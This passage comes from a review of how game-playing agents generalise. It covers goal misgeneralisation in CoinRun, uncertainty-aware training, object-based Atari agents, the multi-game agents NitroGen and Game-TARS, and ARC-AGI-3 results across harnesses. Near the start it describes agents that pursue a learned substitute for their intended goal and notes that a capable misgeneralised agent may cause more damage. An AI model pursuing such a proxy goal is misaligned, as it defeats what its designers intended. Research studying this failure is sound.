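$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here $\eta(R)$ is how plausible each reward was beforehand. $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the path under the other explanation, that a fixed rule with no aim produced it. If the agent scores badly but the first probability is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

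In a test on a small grid, agents had to reach a particular square, and their behaviour was explained either as pursuit of a goal or as a rule without an aim. Each explanation was scored by the negative logarithm of its probability, so a lower score is better. For an agent that went to the square's old position, pursuit of a goal scored 14.1 and the rule scored 30, which makes the goal by far the better explanation. For an agent that got lost when its starting position changed, the scores were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the rule. Nobody could carry out this calculation for a large game.

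These agents may be less unified than the word "goal" suggests. The CoinRun agent, like the Doom agent F1, has an actor and a critic. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's value estimates for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while a visible coin made no clear difference. They then let the agent walk through the end wall. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stayed by the wall, but it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

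Langosco and colleagues consider a capable agent with the wrong goal potentially more dangerous than an incompetent one that gets stuck, because it can do more damage.

### Not knowing which level it is

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, offer an explanation that applies even when no cue is misleading. An agent that has practised on a limited number of levels can't be certain how an unseen level works, so it should hedge or gather information. But ordinary training doesn't teach it to do either.

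They illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. It learns to read every map in the training zoos correctly, so training favours the map. Suppose it then reads only 80% of the maps in new zoos correctly. Looking through the windows would now work better by 15 percentage points, but the robot has learned not to do it.

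The image of a new level may contain everything that an expert would need, but the agent can't interpret all of it. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the agent's position is then the same as in a partially observable game such as Doom, with the level's identity as the hidden information. The best policy is the one with the highest average score over all the games that are consistent with what happened in training:

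$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the training experience, $M$ is a game that fits it, and $J_M(\pi)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ in that game. Ordinary training instead finds the best policy for the training levels alone.

An experiment with a guessing game shows how much this matters. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. Suppose a new picture could be a shirt (50%), a coat (30%) or a dress (20%), and the game stops after 20 guesses.

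| Rule | Expected score on the new picture |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−20) = −10 |
| Guess at random: shirt 42%, coat 32%, dress 26% | about −1.9 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.7 |

The best rule is to eliminate wrong answers one by one, but the agent needs memory to follow it. Without memory, its best option is to guess at random, choosing each answer with a chance roughly proportional to the square root of its probability (0.71, 0.55 and 0.45, which scale to the percentages in the table). On a training picture, the agent is certain of the answer and every rule scores zero, so training can't favour the better ones. Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on this game, and it learned to repeat the same answer at every step. On unseen pictures, it did worse than both a version that guessed at random after its first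 mistake and one that used elimination.

This fits Keshari's finding that an agent in Miner did far worse when it always took its top-ranked action. It may also help explain why random actions during training improved results in CoinRun. But the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is. It should follow the path it knows in a familiar maze and try different turnings in a confusing one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods that add randomness without regard to this uncertainty can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

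The LEEP method trains four policies, each on a different random selection of the training levels. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. The combined policy puts most of its probability on one action when the four agree and spreads it over several when they differ.

With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on unseen levels in three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 levels in Maze, PPO's score on unseen levels fell below the untrained network's during training, while LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without LEEP's penalty also beat PPO but didn't beat LEEP, so the benefit didn't come only from having several networks. Four policies can only crudely represent all the games that fit the training data. LEEP also has no memory,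 so it can hedge between possibilities but can't rule them out as it plays.

The same reasoning applies to the coin. Suppose an agent assigned equal probability to the 10 points coming from the coin or from the right-hand wall. Going straight to the wall would earn 5 points on average. Picking up the coin on the way would earn 10 in either case, provided the detour was safe. The PPO agent also sampled its actions at random, but it still ran past the coin. To plan for both possibilities, it would have had to represent them separately, and nothing in training rewarded it for doing so.

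Uncertainty explains the Atari results less completely. An agent that repeats a failing action might get stuck behind a stopped car in Freeway, but nobody has tested whether this is why DQN's score in that game fell from 27 to 0. If an agent misreads its own character because the colour has changed, better vision would help it more than hedging against uncertainty.

### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

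If the failures come from learning from pixels, one remedy is to tell the agent which objects are on the screen and where. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents of this kind, all trained with PPO. One receives a mask, an image that marks object positions but leaves out the objects' colours and the background. The table compares this agent with the ordinary PPO agent.

| Game and change | PPO with pixels | PPO with object mask |
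|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player's character coloured red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 4,227 → 548 |

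The mask almost completely solves the problem of colour, because a red boxer and a white one have the same mask. The pixel agent's failures were specific to colour changes in the objects it had to track. In Breakout, it scored 413 when all the bricks turned red but only 4 when the paddle and ball did.

Agents that were given objects still failed at most changes to the way a game works. An object list or mask includes the opponent's paddle as well as the ball, so an agent can still use the Pong shortcut. The mask agent nevertheless kept most of its score in Pong, and Blüml and colleagues don't explain why. It did worse than the pixel agent in Freeway with stopped cars. If it had learned to wait for cars to pass, knowing exactly where they were would not have helped.

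The most robust agents in the study were SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees based on objects and the relations between them. One version lost less than 30% of its performance in 9 of the 15 games. So robustness probably depends on how an agent uses objects as well as on its input.

These agents also have drawbacks. The mask agent scored lower than the pixel agent in the ordinary versions of several games, though it had trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million. Someone also has to supply the objects, just as someone had to supply the counts for the StarCraft build-order network. For Atari, Delfosse and colleagues use software that reads the objects from specific locations in the console's memory. Researchers had to work out those locations for each game.

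### What people already know

One could object that the comparison is unfair. The participants in the human study were 18 to 73 years old and had spent years learning that a ball keeps moving when someone stops chasing it and that a stationary car won't run anyone over. The networks started from random weights and were trained on only one game. Blüml and colleagues cite research showing that people have approximate models of how objects move, what causes what, and what others want.

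In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much people depend on prior knowledge. They disguised the contents of a simple game step by step without changing how it worked, for example by redrawing familiar objects so that players could no longer recognise them. With enough hidden, people needed more than 20 minutes to finish a game that had taken them about two. Very general knowledge mattered most, such as the expectation that distinct objects are important and that things which look alike behave alike.

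People's ability to adapt also has limits. HackAtari's changes mostly leave objects recognisable and behaving as a person would expect, so people can use what they already know. Changes that made ladders look like walls and enemies look like fruit would probably produce a much smaller difference between people and agents.

Prior knowledge explains why people cope better with these changes, but that explanation doesn't make the agents more robust. They still lost most of their skill when a boxer changed colour. Some of the changes also require little knowledge of the world. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels, which players may not even notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. DQN had trained on that game for weeks, while the people had played it for about half an hour, but more practice on the same game can't supply what people have learned elsewhere.

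## Do agents trained on many games play games they have never seen?

Researchers can give an agent wider experience by training a single network on many games. The largest such networks learn from tens of thousands of hours of recorded play, and their developers report success in games that the networks had not trained on. These successes are stronger evidence that skill generalises when the new game differs from the training games, the network is unlikely to have encountered it elsewhere, and the network had little practice before the test.

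### One set of controls

Justesen and Risi's network has outputs such as "build a dragoon", which are useless outside StarCraft, so the newer agents use the same controls as people. Game-TARS, an agent from the technology company ByteDance, can move the mouse by a chosen distance, click a mouse button or press keys. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a gamepad. It chooses 16 steps of play at once from a single colour frame of 256 × 256 pixels, setting 16 buttons and the positions of two joysticks for each step.

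The same control can still do different things in different games. The space bar may jump in one game and brake in another, and a mouse movement turns the view further if the player has set a higher sensitivity. *Game-TARS* reports that the agent tended to press the keys common in its training, even when its instructions gave different ones. ByteDance's researchers therefore reassigned keys at random in the training recordings and changed the written instructions to match. In one recording, for example, X might replace W as the key for walking forward. They also multiplied all the mouse movements in a recording by a random factor, so that the agent had to work out the sensitivity from the effects of its earlier movements. Like texture randomisation in Doom, these changes remove regularities that the agent would otherwise memorise.

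Game-TARS uses general controls, which need more training data than specialised actions that pick out objects on the screen. With little data, it did no better in Minecraft than agents with those specialised actions. Adding 200 billion tokens (small pieces of text or image) from other games raised its success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. General image-and-text data and recordings of other software raised it to 72%. Experience of other games therefore seems to help in a game the agent has already trained on, though the larger training sets also meant more training overall.

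### Recovering actions from video

An agent that learns by imitation needs a record of which buttons the player pressed, and most online videos of games don't include one. Video PreTraining (VPT), a 2022 project by Baker and colleagues, solved this problem for Minecraft with an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers the action from its effect. According to Luo and colleagues, the model learned from a smaller set of recordings with known controls, then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video for the agent to imitate.

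Inferring an action is easier than choosing one. If $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action, the two networks estimate

$$\text{agent: } p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad \text{inverse dynamics: } p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, o_{t+1})$$

The inverse-dynamics model also receives the next frame, so it can infer an action from its effect. If the view swings left between two frames, the player probably moved the mouse left, whatever the reason. The agent has to decide whether to turn left before the next frame is available. The inverse-dynamics model still has to learn what each control does to the image, which differs from game to game.

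Magne and colleagues avoided this by using videos in which players display a small picture of a gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the buttons they press lit up. The team collected 71,000 hours of these videos from 818 creators. Software located the gamepad by comparing 25 frames of each video with about 300 known designs, and a network then read the buttons and joysticks. To train this network, the team drew gamepads onto 8 million frames, so that they knew the correct readings. On six games with recorded controls, the network read the buttons with 96% accuracy. Its joystick readings were less exact, with an $R^2$ of 0.84, meaning that they accounted for about 84% of the variation in the true positions.

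The team then dropped every stretch of video in which the player was inactive more than half the time, because an agent trained on all of it too often did nothing. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also covered the gamepad in the training images. Otherwise the agent could have copied the button presses from the picture, much as the Sonic agent relied on the timer in the corner of its screen.

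ByteDance recorded people's keyboard and mouse inputs directly, but the recorded inputs lagged slightly behind the matching frames. An agent trained on such data can learn to infer an action from its visible result, but during play that result appears only after the agent acts. The researchers corrected the delay by matching the recorded mouse movements to the cursor on the screen.

A second problem was repetition. Over 90% of the actions in their recordings were the same as the one before, so an agent could predict most of them by repeating itself. The researchers gave repeated actions less weight in the training loss:

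$$L = -\sum_{t} \gamma^{\,k_t-1} \log p(a_t \mid \text{history}), \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $k_t$ is the number of consecutive steps with the same action, ending at step $t$. If a player walks forward for four steps and then turns, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for the walking and 1 for the turn, so the turn's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 35%. With this change, the agent's accuracy on recorded play fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy on steps where it did not repeat itself rose from 12% to 39%. It also succeeded in 22% of combat tasks in Minecraft instead of 15%, so, as with the StarCraft networks, the agent that predicted recorded play less accurately played better.

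### NitroGen before and after fine-tuning

NitroGen uses flow matching, a way of turning random numbers into a sequence of actions in small steps. In training, the program mixes the player's real actions $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_u = (1-u)\,\epsilon + u\,a, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

The network receives the mixture and the current frame, and learns to predict $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the real actions. If the joystick was at 0.8 and the noise is −0.2, the halfway mixture is 0.3 and the correct direction is 1.0. When NitroGen plays, it starts from noise and takes 16 small steps in the direction it predicts. Different noise can lead to different actions, so the agent can go left or right around an obstacle. Pearce and Zhu's early Counter-Strike network instead steered midway between the two.

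Magne and colleagues first tested NitroGen without fine-tuning on 30 tasks in 10 commercial games, with five attempts at each task. The tasks included boss fights, reaching a location and using special features of a game. NitroGen completed some tasks in games of very different styles. Some of the games have fixed layouts, and the agent may have seen some of these in training, so this was not a test of unseen games. Other games generate new levels for every playthrough, and NitroGen did about equally well in those. This is some evidence that it can handle unseen levels, although 15 attempts per game are only enough to detect a large difference.

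To test NitroGen on unseen games, the team removed one game from the training data, trained the model on the rest, and then fine-tuned it on the missing game. They compared it with an identical network trained from random weights on the same recordings of that game, with the same computing budget. They did this for two games, a 3D action role-playing game and a roguelike seen from above at an angle.

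The paper's headline gain of up to 52% comes from this comparison, so it measures performance after fine-tuning. The 52% gain was on combat tasks in the role-playing game, after fine-tuning on 30 hours of play. The gain was 25% on navigation tasks and only 5% on tasks found only in that game. These gains are relative, so if the network trained from scratch completed 25% of the combat tasks, a 52% gain would mean completing 38%.

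The experiment shows that NitroGen's earlier training is a useful starting point for a new game, but not that NitroGen can play one straight away. Thirty hours is also much more than the ten minutes of play on which Pearce and Zhu fine-tuned their agent, though they changed only the map.

### Game-TARS in browser games and Doom

Game-TARS comes closer to a zero-shot test. Its main training covered more than 20,000 hours of play in about 100 games, and a later stage added about 2,000 hours and brought the total to about 500 games. ByteDance then tested it on four browser games outside the training set: a race, a jumping game, the endless-running game Temple Run and a flying game. The agent did no further training on these games, but it received written instructions with their basic rules and controls.

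For comparison, the researchers recruited at least four people who had never played the games. Game-TARS beat them in the jumping and flying games and came close in most of the others. *Game-TARS* therefore says the agent is close to matching the generality of people new to a game, but several features of the test weaken this claim. The tests of jumping and running lasted only 20 seconds. The games were paused while the agent chose each action, but presumably not for the people. The researchers also reported the agent's best score from at least five runs. An agent that reaches a checkpoint in only 20% of its runs has a 67% chance of reaching it at least once in five ($1 - 0.8^5$). The human figures were best scores too, so the comparison shows how well each could play on a good run, not how reliably they played.

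The researchers tested a small version of Game-TARS on four Doom maps in ViZDoom, measuring the average reward per episode. On almost all of them, it outscored GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, three general-purpose models of 2025. It looked around corners before advancing and dodged projectiles, which the agents in the 2016 competition had not tried to do. But its training games included other shooters, so Doom was a new game in a familiar genre. The researchers also did not compare it with specialist Doom agents such as direct future prediction, so the results do not show how much skill an agent loses by never having practised the game.

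Game-TARS can write out its reasoning before it acts. The researchers compared three versions in several games and found that writing out its reasoning did not help in Doom.

| Version | Doom, reward | 2048 (a number puzzle), score |
|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 13.2 | 445 |
| Reasons at every step | 7.2 | 986 |
| Reasons at selected steps | 11.5 | 924 |

In the puzzle, reasoning roughly doubled the score. In Doom, the version that reasoned at every step reacted late, and it sometimes stopped acting because it concluded that it had already reached its goal. Quick reactions therefore probably carried over to Doom more than any understanding the agent could put into words.

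SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, also plays 3D games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, but a user tells it what to do. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game-playing agents, notes that DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in environments left out of its training. Luo and colleagues classify these tests as bounded tasks, so the agent succeeds if it carries out a limited instruction in an unfamiliar world. It doesn't have to discover the aim of the game or finish it.

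### What carries over

NitroGen and Game-TARS differ in their data, networks, controls and tests, so comparing them can't show which part of the training helps in a new game. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in a controlled study, *Scaling in Games*. They took models already trained on general data and trained them further on recorded play, which is called continued pretraining. Across 120 configurations, they varied the amount of recorded play, the number of game worlds it came from, and the size of the models.

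Luo and colleagues report that more recorded play made the models better in the worlds they had trained on. Training on a greater variety of worlds made them better in related worlds they had not seen, but helped little in distant ones. During the early "interface phase" of training, the models improved across a broad range of worlds, including distant ones, but during the later "world phase" they improved only in the training worlds and related ones.

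Suppose a model trains on survival games in which the player gathers materials and builds a shelter. Early on, it learns that moving the mouse turns the view, holding a key keeps the character walking, and clicking a menu item selects it. This is equally useful in a racing game with the same controls. Later it learns that trees provide wood and that it needs a shelter before nightfall, which helps in another survival game but not in the racing game.

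Invented scores out of 100 show how the two phases would look in a test.

| Test game | Before training | After the interface phase | After the world phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival game used in training | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| Unseen survival game | 5 | 22 | 35 |
| Unseen racing game | 5 | 20 | 21 |

During the world phase, the gap between the racing game and the training game grows from 5 points to 39, although the model does not get worse at racing. A gap can therefore widen because the later training was irrelevant to the new game, even if it did no harm.

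The invented scores also show how much an average over "unseen games" depends on which games are chosen. If eight of ten test games resemble the unseen survival game and two resemble the racing game, the final average is 32.2. With the proportions reversed, the same agent averages 23.8. Commercial games, unlike Procgen's levels, don't come from a common generator, and an agent trained on a thousand action games may still have learned little that is useful in a strategy game.

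Counting games can also make the training look more varied than it is. NitroGen's data come from more than 1,000 games, but 15 of them supply over 1,000 hours each, together at least 37% of the total. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the hours. Magne and colleagues expect their agent to generalise less well to strategy and simulation games, which rely more on planning and keyboard input.

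The two phases are a plausible account of what happens, but Luo and colleagues report only the direction of the effects, not their size. If researchers judged whether two worlds were related by whether skill transferred between them, the finding would also be circular. Experiments that choose the training and test games in advance, based on the skills the games require, are a useful check.

### Related games and conflicting habits

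*From Game Generation to Game Playing* describes an experiment with games from Roblox, a platform for user-made games, in three categories: combat, moving through obstacle courses, and dodging. A separate agent trained on each of the seven possible combinations of these categories. Each agent then played ten episodes of three unseen games, one from each category.

Agents without combat training scored 0 in the shooting game. In the other two games, agents not trained on the matching category scored close to what random play would. All seven agents had practised with a game interface, so knowing the interface was not enough. The training sets were small, at 12 to 21 hours per category, so longer training might have produced skills that the categories share.

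Some combinations of training categories lowered performance. Agents that had also trained on obstacle courses did worse in the dodging game, because they kept moving forward and fell off sooner. Adding either obstacle courses or combat halved the share of training devoted to dodging, but adding combat did not have the same effect, so the habit of running forward probably caused the drop.

NitroGen's results fit this pattern. Its earlier training helped most with combat and navigation, which many games share, and least with features specific to one game. The average gain was also larger in the role-playing game (25%) than in the roguelike (10%), whose style is rarer in the training data. This comparison covers only two games, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

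An agent can misapply a habit even in a game that resembles one it has learned. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent that learned to play Genshin Impact, an open-world exploration game. The researchers tested it in three other games that resemble Genshin Impact to varying degrees. One was Honkai: Star Rail, which has some of the same controls but has turn-based fights and separate zones instead of an open world. The agent carried over behaviour that relies on jumping, although Honkai: Star Rail has no jump. This mistake doesn't fit neatly into either of Zhang and colleagues' phases, since it involves both what a key does and how one gets around the world.

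A model can also score higher partly because it has practised the format of the test, even if it is no better at the games themselves. *Game2Player* (2026) compares two kinds of training recordings from browser games. In one, a model that understands images and text played from screenshots, with the game paused at each step, and kept notes. In the other, purpose-written programs played. On a benchmark that uses the first format, 190,000 examples in that format raised a small model's progress from 12.7% to 25.1%, while 1.37 million examples from the programs raised it to only 17.3%. On GameWorld, the programs' recordings worked best.

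### Playing at once or after practice

Training on many games may also help an agent learn a new one, even if it plays the new game no better at first. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tested this for world models, networks that predict the next screen from the current one and the player's action. The models trained on 2 to 20 games and then adapted to five unseen ones, using 1,000 recorded transitions from one screen to the next.

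Before adapting to the new games, no model predicted more than 3% of their screens exactly, however many games it had trained on. After adapting, the model trained on two games predicted 26.8% exactly, and the model trained on 20 predicted 35.3%. With a similar amount of data, training on more games also helped more than training on more recordings of each game. A model trained on two recordings from each of 20 games reached 34.0%, while one trained on all the recordings from four games reached 29.2%.

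These results measure how well the models predict screens, not how well agents play, and each model was trained only once. But if game-playing agents behave the same way, a zero-shot test would miss most of what broad training contributes.

A small agent that Yi, Yang and colleagues trained in 2026 gives more direct evidence about playing an unseen game. Luo and colleagues report that it learned from hand-written programs that played two or three browser games, then played other browser games. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one unseen game and 24 of 30 in another, compared with 19 and 12 for the best alternative methods. Every method scored zero on the second task in each game, because the task required more progress than the 100-step limit allowed. On that task, the agent got clearly further than the alternatives in Doodle Jump (39.4% of the way, compared with 24.3%) but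 not in GeoDash (58.0%, compared with 59.6%). The method requires the games' actions to correspond, so these tests avoid one of the difficulties of moving to an arbitrary game.

### Whether the game was really new

A network may have encountered a game even if the recorded play it trained on left that game out. Game-TARS and Lumine both started from models already trained on large collections of images and text, which may well have included pictures and guides for well-known games. Doom has been popular since 1993, so the base model of Game-TARS had probably trained on some material about it. That could help the agent play by letting it recognise monsters, though recognising them isn't enough to shoot them.

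Testing the agent on a newer game can rule this out. Wuthering Waves, another of the three games in *Lumine*, came out after the base model's training data cutoff, so the agent is unlikely to have known it. Lumine could still follow the game's on-screen directions, defeat enemies and manage equipment there. This is better evidence than the Doom test that an agent can play a game absent from its training data. But the researchers chose Wuthering Waves partly because it resembles Genshin Impact, so the result doesn't show that the agent could play an unfamiliar kind of game.

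*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) trained a small agent on 395 browser games, all separate from the GameWorld games used to test it. During training, the agent was told only to find out the controls and make progress, with no description of the individual game. It therefore had to practise working out each game, which Game-TARS did not have to do in the browser tests because its instructions explained the rules.

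### New quests and a running clock

Gamer, a 2026 agent that builds on Zhang and colleagues' study, shows how much an agent can achieve within a single game through further training. Luo and colleagues report that its continued pretraining used about 2,400 hours of play from public collections and from Honkai: Star Rail. The agent then trained on about 1,000 hours of annotated play in that game to learn to follow instructions, and finally practised with rewards that the game could verify. It uses a keyboard and mouse throughout.

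Gamer's developers left two side quests out of its training. After continued pretraining, the agent reached 34.4% of the milestones in one and 47.9% in the other. After all three stages, it reached 80.0% and 83.6%. These figures combine the effects of the two later stages, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from imitation and how much from reward. Luo and colleagues stress that this is a test of new tasks in a familiar game. The agent already knew the controls, how the world works and probably many of its places. According to Zhang and colleagues, knowledge of a world should help most in such cases.

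Gamer's developers also measured how much worse an agent plays when the game doesn't pause while the agent chooses an action. They ran each of four public game benchmarks twice, once with pauses and once without. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version of Gamer, after continued pretraining, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Agent | Average score, game paused | Average score, game running |
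|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 17.6 |
| Gamer, after continued pretraining | 33.9 | 29.5 |

When the game pauses while the models decide, the general-purpose model scores well ahead of Gamer. Without pauses, the enemy can move before the model has decided, which makes even a good decision of little use. The general-purpose model then loses two-thirds of its score and falls behind Gamer, which loses about an eighth.

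Pausing therefore affects which agent appears to generalise better. The tests of NitroGen, of Game-TARS in browser games, and of the seven agents trained on Roblox games all paused the game, so they measure whether an agent can choose suitable actions in an unseen game but not whether it can do so in time. Doom agents had to do both in the 2016 and 2017 competitions, but their networks were small enough to keep up. The large models with the most knowledge relevant to unfamiliar games are often the slowest. Luo and colleagues report another comparison, on 60 unseen tasks with the game's state given as text. GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a faster model in five of six types of game when the games paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, while the faster model averaged 13.5.

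## Can general-purpose models work out an unfamiliar game while playing it?

An agent like DQN doesn't change its policy during play. If a move fails, the agent will choose it again the next time the screen looks the same. A person playing an unfamiliar game tries each button to see what it does and drops whatever doesn't work.

General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which are large networks that learn from text, images and code, can also adapt to a game as they play. They accept a long record of the game as input, including earlier screens, past actions and their own notes, and their choices can change as the record grows. Their weights stay fixed, so this still counts as a zero-shot test.

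### Ruling out rules

Working out a game can be described as narrowing down the rules it might have. If $M$ is a possible set of rules and $h$ is what has happened so far, then

$$P(M \mid h) = \frac{P(M)\,P(h \mid M)}{\sum_{M'} P(M')\,P(h \mid M')}$$

In a game without chance, $P(h \mid M)$ is 1 if the rules fit everything that has happened and 0 if they don't. Suppose a player thinks the right arrow either moves a yellow block one cell (60%), slides it until it hits something (30%), or sends it to the nearest yellow square (10%). The player presses the key and the block moves six cells, stopping on a yellow square beside a wall. That rules out the first possibility, and the other two rise to 75% and 25%. The best next move is one that would have different results under the two remaining rules, such as pressing the key where there is a wall but no yellow square.

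This is the strategy of elimination that DQN failed to learn in Ghosh and colleagues' clothing game. A language model can use it without calculating the probabilities, by writing down a guess, testing it and crossing it out if it fails. Its first guesses, the $P(M)$ in the formula, come from its earlier training.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 puzzle games that the foundation built to test whether models can work out an unfamiliar game while playing it. Each screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo an action and click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, though one action may set off a short animation. The foundation tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what counts as winning or what the keys do.

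The designers tried to make knowledge of other games useless. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act on purpose, which people already bring to games. The designers also compared the games with each other, and considered two too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions.

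The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck.

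### How the score works

The score depends on the number of actions, not on time or cost. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent needs $a_l$, the scores for the level and for a game with $n$ levels are

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

where $k$ is the number of levels the agent completes. Later levels count for more. An agent also gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline, but this can't make up for levels it didn't complete.

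An agent that completes three of five levels, using twice as many actions as people on each, scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 10%. If it had used as few actions as people, it would have scored 40%. The foundation stops an agent that uses five times the human median on a level, and finishing at that limit earns about 4% for the level. An agent can therefore complete quite a few levels and still get a low score.

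The scores at the March 2026 release were too low for that to explain much. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent that took three times as many actions as people and completed only the first of five levels in every game would score 0.74%.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The best score on the semi-private games rose quickly over the next six months. These scores come from the foundation's Standard harness, the program that passes screens to the model and actions back to the game.

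| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The recorded games give some idea of what improved. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Opus 4.8 described the screen as objects and systems, whereas its predecessor had described pictures. It got through early levels but still committed to a wrong intermediate goal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated some puzzles into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. It also completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize tested it at only one level of reasoning effort because time was short.

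### What a model can remember

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores from the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The games and the model's weights were the same for both scores.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. Models like Astra also reason before they reply, and that hidden reasoning doesn't carry over to the next move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning, and when the record gets too long, it compresses it, a step called compaction. The choice of harness had a large effect at every level of reasoning effort.

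| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning turned off through the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort through the Standard harness. Keeping track of earlier discoveries seems to matter more in these games than thinking longer about each move. That could also explain why turning reasoning off beat low effort on the Standard harness. A model with no hidden reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't say whether this is the reason.

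OpenAI had already argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, conditionally accepted the argument, telling The Decoder in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that settings open to every customer are fair if nobody developed them for this benchmark, but that harnesses made to solve it are not.

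Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Opus 5's 30.16%, because the foundation gave both models the same simple setup. The 99.9% Astra scored with the memory features is better evidence of what it can do in such games, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78%, which is unfair because Sol got that score without the memory features.

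Newer models have caught up. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't specify the harness, but it puts GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these scores probably relied on the providers' own memory features and aren't comparable with the 62.7%.

The same list shows that the ability is far from universal. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the foundation's previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Solving ARC-AGI-2 means inferring a rule from a few worked examples. ARC-AGI-3 appears to require a separate skill, because the solver has to produce the examples itself by choosing what to try.

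### Notes, programs and people

Astra's notes resemble a private shorthand. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player is facing. Others list the coordinates of controls and the order in which to use them. When researchers let Astra run code, it wrote programs for individual games. In a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against the screen.

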